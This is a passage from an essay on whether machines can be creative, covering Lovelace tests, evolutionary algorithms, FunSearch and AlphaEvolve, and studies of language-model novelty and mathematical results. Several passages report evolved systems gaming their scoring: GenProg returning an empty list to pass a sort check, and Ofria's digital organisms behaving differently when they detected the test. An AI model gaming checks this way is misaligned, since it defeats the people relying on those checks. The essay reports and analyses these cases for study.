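This adds an overly strict requirement that the task have no known algorithm. A simple algorithm can also find proofs in a formal system by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. It would take absurdly long for any interesting theorem, as computing perfect play in Go would. If the existence of such a method ruled out originality, nobody who found a formal proof would have originated anything. Bringsjord has a better point about standards. The rules of Go define winning, while a novelist has to judge what makes a sentence good without such a definition. He accepted that a machine might show creativity in solving problems, or even in putting an artefact to a completely new use, but he did not count either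 as genuine origination.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds origination in ordinary conversation, since people produce new sentences that suit the circumstances almost every time they talk. If this counts as origination, the encyclopedia argues, then the Turing test is a good test for it after all, and whether computers can do it is an open question. That standard may be too low, since much small talk is new only in the way that a long multiplication nobody has done before is new.

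### Riedl's replacement and its successors

Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test drops the earlier Lovelace Test's requirement that the designer be baffled. A human evaluator picks a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints, which can be anything expressible in ordinary language. The machine must produce an artefact of that type that meets the constraints to the evaluator's satisfaction. A referee who knows the art form can veto any demand that would be unrealistic for an average person. In Riedl's example, the machine must write a love story about a boy and a girl. Aliens have to carry the boy off, and the girl has to rescue the whole world with a talking cat as her helper.

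The test also yields a score. Each evaluator sets a task with one constraint, then one with two, and so on until the machine fails. If the machine first fails evaluator *i* at test *nᵢ*, and there are *m* evaluators, the score is (*n*₁ + … + *nₘ*) / *m*. For example, three evaluators whose tests end at 5, 8 and 11 give a score of 8. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but that would be 7 here, because every series ends in a failure. Both measures rank machines in the same order. There is no score at which a machine counts as intelligent or creative. The artefact doesn't have to be beautiful, only as good as an unskilled person could make.

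When Riedl wrote, he judged that no story generator could pass the test, mainly because most of them needed someone to describe the story's world in advance. Chatbots now write about the boy, the aliens and the cat on request. That is real progress, and because the evaluator can add constraints, the machine is unlikely to have simply retrieved a stored story. But Lovelace could accept this result and keep her objection, because a machine that meets a list of requirements is doing what someone ordered it to perform, and the test does not establish where the rest of the story came from.

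Later researchers have mostly followed Riedl in evaluating the product. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) measures the creativity of language models by varying the number of constraints on a story, up to 39, and scoring the stories for qualities such as grammar and likability. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) examines whether people can recognize AI-generated art and how highly they regard it. It cites Boden's suggestion that an artistic program would pass a Turing test if people could not tell its work from a person's, or if they saw as much aesthetic value in it.

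Researchers still have no agreed way to measure creativity. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes current methods as highly fragmented and notes that results can change with how researchers set up the evaluation. Its own study used 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and a language model acting as judge rated the stories on creativity and ten related concepts.

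## How can mutation and selection produce what nobody specified?

Natural selection had no programmer, and nobody had to know in advance what it would produce. Living things copied themselves with occasional errors, and some copies left more descendants than others. Over billions of years this produced eyes, wings and human programmers. So a mechanical process can yield good designs that no mind conceived beforehand, and anyone who thinks a computer cannot do the same has to explain what the computer lacks. The usual answer is that the people who run evolution on a computer also decide what counts as success.

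### The procedure

An evolutionary algorithm has five steps:

1. Represent each candidate as a string of symbols or numbers from which a computer can build or run it.
2. Vary the candidates, by copying them with random changes or by joining part of one to part of another.
3. Score every copy with the fitness function.
4. Keep the better copies and discard most of the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

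The procedure needs no insight into the problem. A change that raises the score tends to survive even if nobody can explain why it helps.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, argue that computers running such procedures are real instances of evolution, not just simulations of it. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and competition, whatever the material. They also distinguish breeding from natural selection. A horse breeder decides which horses to mate, and most engineering applications work similarly, with a fitness function automating the choice. In nature nobody decides, and whatever manages to reproduce carries on into the next generation.

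### Dawkins's weasel

The best-known illustration comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The task is to arrive at a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. A monkey at a typewriter with 26 letters and a space bar would have to get all 28 right at once. The number of possible strings is

27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰,

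so blind guessing succeeds once in about that many tries. A computer making ten million guesses a second since the universe began would have made only about 4 × 10²⁴.

Dawkins's program instead starts from one random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, and keeps the copy that has the most characters in common with the target. That copy becomes the parent of the next generation. Suppose there are 100 copies in each generation and every character has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. At first nearly every generation brings an improvement, because almost any position could gain a right letter. Progress slows as the errors run out. When 27 characters are right and one is wrong, a copy completes the sentence only if the wrong character mutates to the right one and the other 27 stay as they are. The chance of this is

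(0.05 × 1/27) × (1 − 0.05 × 26/27)²⁷ ≈ 0.00185 × 0.264 ≈ 0.00049.

With 100 copies, the chance of getting the last letter right is about 5% per generation. Meanwhile, the program hardly ever loses a correct letter, because about a quarter of the copies keep all 27 correct letters. The whole run takes tens of generations, or several thousand copies. The run that Dawkins printed took 43 generations.

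Evolution needs fewer tries than guessing because the fitness function gives credit for partial success. If it gave one point for the complete sentence and nothing for anything else, selection could not favor one incomplete candidate over another, and the program would again be guessing. Evolution therefore works well on problems where a slightly better candidate can be recognized as better, and badly on problems where a candidate has no value until every part is right.

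Dawkins's weasel program does not answer the objection from programming, because its fitness function contains the target sentence. Shakespeare wrote that sentence, Dawkins typed it in, and a one-line program could have printed it without any evolution. Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in this respect, since natural selection has no distant target and favours only what survives and reproduces at the time. He used it to show that cumulative selection is much faster than chance, and it succeeds at that.

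### Goals without designs

Engineers rarely know in advance which design will work, so their fitness functions usually specify what a design should do but not what it should look like.

In the early 2000s, engineers working for NASA used evolution to design a small antenna for the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. One version of their algorithm represented an antenna as instructions for extending, bending and branching a wire. Simulation software calculated how each antenna would radiate, and the fitness function favored those that came closest to the mission's requirements. The resulting antennas looked like bent paper clips. The engineers had specified the signal they wanted but none of the bends. In tests, the evolved antennas outperformed one that a contractor had designed by hand. When a change of orbit altered the requirements, the engineers adjusted the fitness function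 and evolved new antennas in less than a month. One of the new designs went into space on all three satellites in March 2006.

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, using a chip that software can rewire. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock. He started with random wirings, loaded each onto the real chip, and scored it by how differently its output voltage responded to the two tones. After a few thousand generations he had a circuit that worked. Most of the cells turned out to be irrelevant, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed the values of some cells that had no wired path to the output. It also did worse on another part of the same chip. The circuit apparently relied on electrical properties of that particular piece of silicon, which nobody had written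 into a program and which Thompson did not fully understand. The objector's first premise holds only if the silicon counts as input, and in that case some of the credit for the circuit belongs to the input.

Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, cite both cases as evidence that evolution can design unexpected solutions. They went further and evolved whole robots without simulating them. A robot arm, called the mother robot, glued together motorized and wooden cubes according to a genome of one to five genes. Each gene specified which cube to add, where to put it and how its motor should move. The arm then placed the finished robot in a test area, where an overhead camera recorded how far it crawled. The fitness function was speed. The fastest robots' genomes were used to make the next generation, some unchanged,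 some mutated and some combined from two parents.

The researchers ran five experiments with ten generations of ten robots each. In one, on soft foam, the average speed of the best three robots rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres a second. In another, they fixed the motor settings so that only the robots' construction could evolve, and the average still doubled, from 3.1 to 6.2. Speeds at least doubled in three of the five experiments and rose by 81% and 44% in the other two, although the experiment with the 44% rise began with designs that had already done well. People took the robots apart after each test, and in the experiment with the 44% rise they also steadied wobbly robots while the arm built them. The University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species* therefore overstated both the speed gains and the lack of human help when it announced that speeds had more than doubled without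 any human intervention.

Fumiya Iida, one of the builders, claimed in *How we built a robot that can evolve* that the mother robot "effectively demonstrated creativity". If there was creativity, it is odd to credit it to the mother robot, the arm that did the gluing. A person with a glue gun who followed the same genomes would have built the same robots. The designs came from the whole repeated process of copying genomes, changing them at random and measuring the robots' speeds.

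### When the fitness function gets its way

The collection by Lehman and colleagues contains 32 first-hand accounts of digital evolution surprising the people who ran it. The organizers asked researchers for such stories and chose these from 90 submissions, so we cannot infer from them how common surprises are. They do show that what people score can be very different from what they want.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated world with gravity. He hoped they would walk, and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. At first he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further, so he had to let the creatures settle before he began measuring.

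GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, gave a similar result. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, and scored each repair by whether the output was in order. The winning version always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In a third case, evolution produced a system of lenses that performed twice as well as two families of designs thought likely to be the best possible, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

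Arthur Samuel thought that any intention a machine seemed to have was its programmer's or derived from it. But Sims did not intend the towers, and saying that he intended them indirectly by writing a rule about speed would be strained. Their design came from the process. These are still awkward examples for a defender of machine creativity. An empty list is new and surprising, but useless to anyone with numbers to sort. The falling towers amuse people, but they are good only by the standard of a rule that Sims discarded when he saw what it rewarded. He judged their value himself, as a person nearly always does in this kind of work, using knowledge he had not managed to put into the fitness function.

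### Language models as a source of variation

Most random changes to a computer program break it, and a useful change to twenty lines of code is very unlikely to happen by chance. This limited which programs people could evolve. Language models largely removed that limit because they can generate changes that make sense.

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model that proposes programs with an ordinary program that scores them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each axis, without any three lying in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, one can choose at most four of the nine points. Nobody knows the maximum beyond six dimensions.

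The researchers wrote a simple procedure that adds points one at a time, in order of priority, and skips any point that would complete a line. They left the priority rule to evolution, starting from a rule that treated all points alike. At each step:

- FunSearch picks two earlier rules, favouring high scorers, and shows them to the language model from worse to better.
- The model writes what might come next in the series.
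- The scoring program runs the new rule, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.

The system keeps several separate populations so that one early success does not crowd out everything else, and it periodically replaces the worst half with descendants of the rest. The language model never changes. After about a million proposals, the researchers had a rule that chose 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496.

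Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result is a clear sign that the model did not retrieve the answer from its training data. That is right about the set of 512 points, although the ideas in the rule may well have come from code that people wrote. The researchers could also read the rule. In a related problem, they noticed that an evolved rule treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and they got considerably further by restricting the search to symmetrical solutions.

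*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more powerful successor to FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. It also uses stronger language models and typically needs thousands of proposals rather than the millions FunSearch needed. In a diagram in the paper, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?".

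On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Its most famous result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve led to a method with 48, for matrices that may contain complex numbers. The researchers gave it a standard program that searches for multiplication methods, and evolution improved that program, in one example through 15 successive mutations.

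Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement in 56 years "in this setting". The qualification matters because other methods save multiplications by assuming that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) recalls that Winograd found such a method in 1967 and Waksman another in 1970. A later formula of this kind, by Rosowski, needs 46 multiplications for the 4 × 4 case. The assumption holds for ordinary numbers but fails for matrices, so these methods, unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's, cannot be applied to large matrices by cutting them into blocks. AlphaEvolve's method relied on complex numbers, but within weeks *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) showed how to do without them.

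AlphaEvolve also improved the systems it runs on. The researchers used it to speed up matrix multiplication in the training of Gemini, the family of language models behind AlphaEvolve, and this shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. The reduction is small, but it means AlphaEvolve helped to build the models it depends on. Other evolved programs improved scheduling in Google's data centres and simplified a circuit in its chips. Outsiders have to rely on Google's word for these gains because they can't check them line by line, as they can a multiplication method.

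The strongest follow-up of 2026 is probably *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^*ω* steps when *n* is very large, where *ω* is the exponent. The school method gives 3, Strassen's gives 2.81, and repeated use of the 48-multiplication method gives 2.79. Theorists had already reached about 2.37 by other means, so the 2025 result didn't improve the record for the exponent, but the 2026 paper does. As its title indicates, AlphaEvolve contributed alongside other optimization methods. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to get new results on how many ones a table of zeros and ones can hold while avoiding certain patterns. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company's engineers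 built an evolved circuit into its next generation of AI chips, although its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the design "so counterintuitive".

### The people who choose the fitness function

An objector can accept all of these results and reply that the machine was still carrying out an order, because people decided what to score. They specified the antenna's signal, though not the bends that would produce it.

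The reply is strong for the weasel, where the fitness function contains the answer, but weak for matrix multiplication. A computer can quickly check that a method multiplies matrices correctly and count its multiplications, yet people who could do both failed for 56 years to find a method with 48. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe such problems as easy to evaluate and hard to solve. The harder a problem is to solve compared with checking an answer, the less of the solution the fitness function can contain in any useful sense, because recognizing a solution doesn't require knowing how to produce one.

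Choosing what to score can still be difficult and inventive work, and the people who do it deserve some of the credit for what the machine produces. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts worked with AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They had to give it a description of the problem, a starting program and a scoring method, and they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards guided it towards valid solutions.

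People also design the search. In AlphaEvolve, the language model "only proposes candidates inside a fixed, human-designed search loop" (*AgentDiscover*, 2026). Newer systems leave more of the search to AI. Meta-Harness, which improves the software around a language model, has no selection rule. An AI agent reads every earlier version with its score and decides what to change next. People no longer choose the parents or the mutations, though they still choose the score. Whether this still counts as evolution is debatable, since an agent that studies the record and picks a direction is doing something closer to research.

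Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who both contributed to the collection of surprises, tried removing the objective instead. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from those before it. They scored a candidate *x* by

novelty(*x*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*,

where the *d*s are the distances between its behaviour and the *k* most similar behaviours so far. In one experiment, simulated robots had to find their way through a maze with tempting dead ends. Rewarding robots for finishing close to the exit trapped the population in a dead end that lay near it, and this approach solved the hard version of the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search used nothing except where each robot ended up, without regard to the exit, and solved it in 39. Once robots had finished in all the places that are easy to reach, the only way to be new was to get around more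 walls.

Novelty search shows that evolution can solve a problem that isn't specified in its fitness function, but the result still depends on people's choices. Lehman and Stanley chose to measure novelty by a robot's final position. If they had chosen something else, such as the number of turns, the search might never have produced a robot that reached the exit. The maze's walls also helped by limiting the number of useless ways a robot could be different.

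Another approach lets the problems evolve as well. In 2019 Lehman, Stanley and others introduced POET, which starts with a simulated two-legged walker on nearly flat ground. It repeatedly adds gaps, stumps and slopes to the ground, keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and tries out walkers from one course on others. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not. No human designed these courses, although a person had still chosen the goal of crossing them.

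A population with no fitness function comes closest to nature. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time or storage space. Charles Ofria was studying how such organisms cope with high mutation rates, and for one experiment he wanted to stop them from getting better at copying themselves. His system therefore tested each new mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied themselves quickly outside it.

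Ofria changed the test to use random inputs, as in the normal environment, but copying rates kept rising. Certain tasks earned an organism extra speed, and some organisms had evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and then an even chance of running fast afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

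It makes little sense to attribute this result to the experimenter's goal, because he was trying to prevent it. Ofria and his colleagues wrote the instructions the organisms run on and the rule that made organisms run faster if they performed certain tasks, but they did not decide what would thrive under those conditions. An objector could say that whoever sets the conditions is responsible for what evolves under them, but that makes her a cause of the designs rather than their author, as a teacher is a cause of a pupil's essay.

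Research on open-ended evolution tries to build artificial worlds that keep producing new kinds of thing, as nature has, but it remains far from that goal. These worlds tend to produce a burst of novelty and then settle down, and none has come near the variety of life in a pond. Removing the fitness function also doesn't give anything an aim. Ofria's organisms copied themselves faster although nobody wanted them to, but it would be a stretch to say that a few dozen lines of code wanted to. Natural selection did eventually produce creatures with wants, so a process without aims can give rise to things that have them, but no experiment described here has repeated that.

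### Variation and selection in the head

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people also create by variation and selection. He thought every real gain in knowledge requires a way of producing variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving those selected. In thinking, the variations are trial ideas, which we can test in imagination before taking the risk of acting on them. If he was right, an inventor's thinking follows the same basic process as an evolutionary algorithm, except that the algorithm's steps can be observed.

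Campbell called the variation "blind", meaning that whatever produces the ideas does not already favour the ones that will turn out to be right. He did not mean that all ideas are equally likely or that they come at random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole horizon is blind in this sense, even though it moves regularly. Campbell reasoned that if a thinker knew in advance which idea would work, she had already made the discovery, and we would need to explain how.

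Dean Keith Simonton, another psychologist, looked for evidence in the careers of scientists and artists. He found that the number of successful works a person produces in a given period tends to rise with their total output, so their success rate stays roughly constant over a career. If creators could foresee which ideas would succeed, we would expect that rate to rise with experience. The finding suggests that they can't, but it isn't decisive. People may choose harder problems as they improve, which would hold the success rate down, and published work has already been through selection, so we can learn little from it about how the ideas first arose.

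Simonton later gave the theory a mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that a person comes up with an idea at the outset, *u* its usefulness, and *v* how far she already knows it to be useful, each between 0 and 1. Then

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*),
sightedness = *p* × *u* × *v*.

Suppose an idea is fully useful (*u* = 1), but its author is unlikely to think of it and barely suspects its value (*p* = *v* = 0.1). Its creativity is 0.81 and its sightedness is 0.01. If *p* and *v* are both 0.9 instead, its creativity is 0.01 and its sightedness is 0.81. Simonton concludes that highly creative ideas have to be largely blind, but the formulas guarantee this result. Under these formulas, an idea is less creative whenever its author had good reason to expect it to work, and a critic can reject that assumption. An engineer who reasons her way to a new bridge design and is confident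 from the start that the bridge will stand may be as creative as one who stumbles on the same design.

Dennett defended the broader philosophical claim, especially in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that natural selection is an algorithmic process, that all good design must ultimately come from such unintelligent processes, and that human minds are among their products. On his view, a mind that tests ideas before acting does the same kind of work as evolution, but faster and more efficiently. If he is right, people have no special power of origination that mechanisms lack. Samuel expected his readers to reject the idea that people are as mechanical as machines, but Dennett accepts it and does not think it diminishes creativity.

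The main criticism is that human variation is guided. A strong chess player considers only a handful of the thirty or so legal moves, mostly good ones. The psychologist Robert Sternberg and others have argued that creative people likewise use what they know to choose promising directions. Lehman and colleagues themselves say that evolution lacks the "foresight and intentionality" of human creativity. Liane Gabora, also a psychologist, makes the more radical criticism that a creative thinker often has no set of rival ideas to select from, only one vague idea that changes as the thinker considers it from different sides.

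Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* became a test case because they survive and he dated and numbered many of them. Simonton argued that, as the theory predicts, Picasso tried out figures and abandoned them rather than moving steadily towards the finished painting. Robert Weisberg replied that the main arrangement is already visible in the earliest sketches, so Picasso was filling in a plan. Both descriptions can be true, since Picasso might have known what the composition should be and still have needed trial and error to choose figures such as the horse.

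Campbell answered the criticism from guidance by arguing that a sense of where to look, such as the chess player's, is itself knowledge that somebody had to acquire by earlier trial and error. His theory can then still explain where knowledge ultimately comes from, but he has to concede that the player at the board isn't searching blindly now. The theory also becomes less useful for telling a creative act from a routine one, since both depend on the same long history of trial and error.

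The criticism applies fully to the weasel and to Thompson's circuit, where mutations were as likely to do harm in one place as another, but much less to systems built on language models. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the model in AlphaEvolve a "domain-knowledgeable" mutation operator and says it is "not randomly wandering". In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the model writes that an image classifier has only three blocks and would benefit from more capacity, then proposes code that adds more blocks. The written reason may not be what produced the change, but the change is plainly better than chance. Better guidance probably also helps explain why AlphaEvolve needs far fewer proposals than FunSearch did.

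A critic who thinks creativity needs guided variation therefore can't dismiss these systems as blind. She can still say that their guidance comes from the people whose text they learned from, but a chess player's guidance also comes largely from other people.

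## Are the results of today's AI systems creative?

Whether a machine's proof or poem is new, surprising and valuable is a separate question from whether the machine created it. We can judge the work itself by checking the proof or comparing the poem with earlier ones, but to judge whether the machine created it, we have to know how the machine produced it and decide which ways of producing something count as creating it.

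### Research ideas, before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a blind comparison of ideas from people and from a language model. They paid 49 language technology researchers to write one project proposal each within ten days, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. For each proposal, a system built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another on the same topic. The system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small trial, experts did no better than chance at identifying which of the rewritten proposals came from the machine.

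Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. When one of the investigators chose the best of the machine's ideas, the average novelty score rose to 5.81. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

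The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Most came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas, so the machine's ideas beat fairly ordinary human ones. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the sorting only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People also supplied the topics, a proposal template and six worked examples for the system to imitate.

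A proposal can sound new and promising without leading anywhere, so the same team had people try the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, 24 from the machine and 19 from experts. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers about their results, which other researchers then reviewed blind.

| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Machine's ideas, before | Machine's ideas, after |
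|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine's scores fell significantly further than the experts' on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The study does show that the machine's ideas had looked better on paper than they turned out to be. If creativity requires value as well as novelty, the earlier result overstated how creative they were. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in mid-2024, and the finding may not hold for the much stronger models people use now.

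### How alike the answers are

Of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. It repeated itself even though it was given the titles of its earlier ideas and instructed to avoid them. Reviewers who read one proposal at a time don't see this kind of repetition.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition on a larger scale. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had really made to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. To compare two answers, they turned each into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and computed

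similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (length of *a* × length of *b*),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. In 79% of cases, the answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also resembled each other, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

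These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, which makes them more similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so shared subject and format explain only part of the similarity. But nobody had given the same requests to people, so we don't know whether the models repeat themselves more than a crowd of human writers would.

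Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, though a minority compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Rewording the prompt made the answers more diverse.

The model wrote each of the 50 answers with no record of the others. A poet who lost her memory after every attempt might also write about the river 50 times, and we wouldn't conclude that she lacked imagination the first time. Sameness across attempts is therefore weak evidence about whether any single answer is creative. It matters more for the value of the products, because millions of people use a small number of models, and a metaphor that is new to each person who asks for it can still be very stale.

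Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, did have a human comparison. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and used a language model to identify a few earlier works that probably inspired each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. Only 12.1% of the human papers set out mainly to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model. Similarly, 5.1% of the papers relied mainly on combining or unifying existing methods, compared with 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. To summarize the gap, the researchers used

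distance = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + … + |*p*₇ − *q*₇|),

where the *p*s and *q*s are the shares of human and machine ideas in each of seven categories. For the reasons that ideas gave for a new study, even the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a distance of 0.348. More than a third of its ideas would have to change category to match the human distribution.

Part of this difference may come from the set-up. The models were instructed to find gaps across several papers, which encourages them to propose connections. The human ideas came from thousands of teams and had already survived months of work and peer review, while each model answered in one go. A language model also assigned the categories, although two of the researchers checked a sample and mostly agreed with it. Still, the difference is large and appears in every model. Vagueness alone doesn't explain it, since the ideas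 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 for how precisely they identified a problem, compared with 2.56 for the human ideas.

### Ten words as different as possible

The Divergent Association Task is a short creativity test that people and models can take in the same form. Test-takers list ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and a computer scores the list by the average distance in meaning between them. Including related words such as "cat", "dog" and "hamster" lowers the score. Among people, those who score high also tend to score high on other tests of creativity.

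Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people on a creativity task. Several models beat the human average, but none matched the average of the more creative half. When the researchers made GPT-4 pick its words more randomly, its average rose above 72% of the human scores. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* used the same task and also found people ahead at the top of the range, though it found machines no more creative than people on average.

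There are two reasons to be cautious about both results. First, the test scores each list separately, so a model can do well by giving nearly the same good list every time. At its ordinary setting, GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and a later version put "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. Second, studies of people established the link between this test and other kinds of creativity, and people have to search their memories for distant words. We can't assume that the link holds for a system that produces words in another way.

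Larger or newer models don't reliably do better either. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used a variant of the task that also accounts for whether the words are appropriate. Smaller model families often did best, while advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful contributes to this. That would make sense, since unusual answers are often bad, and a developer who rewards reliably acceptable answers will also discourage some good unusual ones.

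### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics provides clearer evidence of novelty, because a model can't have copied a solution that didn't exist. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one of the company's unreleased models disproved the conjecture, and OpenAI announced the result in May 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, was impressed.

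Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists this result in *About FrontierMath* among AI's "significant autonomous contributions" to mathematics. "Autonomous" here means operational autonomy. People posed the problem, and OpenAI came across the disproof while testing the model. But they did not need a formula for measuring progress towards the answer, whereas users of AlphaEvolve have to write a scoring rule for each problem.

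OpenAI followed this with ten more results, each on a long-standing open problem, from an internal version of its next model, Astra. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments using computing that would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

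Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not that its ideas are new. OpenAI had said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". After mathematicians read the manuscripts closely, several told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The model therefore contributed less to those two results than it had seemed to, but it still contributed something, since nobody had used the ideas to finish the proofs. Human mathematicians often build on recent papers too, but they are expected to cite them, partly so that others can tell what is new. Both the model and the people who prepared the manuscripts failed to do this properly.

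A list of successes also leaves out the failures. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. If the model had tried thousands, ten successes would be much weaker evidence of its ability, although each proof would be just as good.

Epoch AI's new benchmark deals with this by fixing the list of problems in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 problems that Erdős posed and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each problem was stated exactly in Lean, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains. A model had to prove or disprove it alone, in one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of five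 systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

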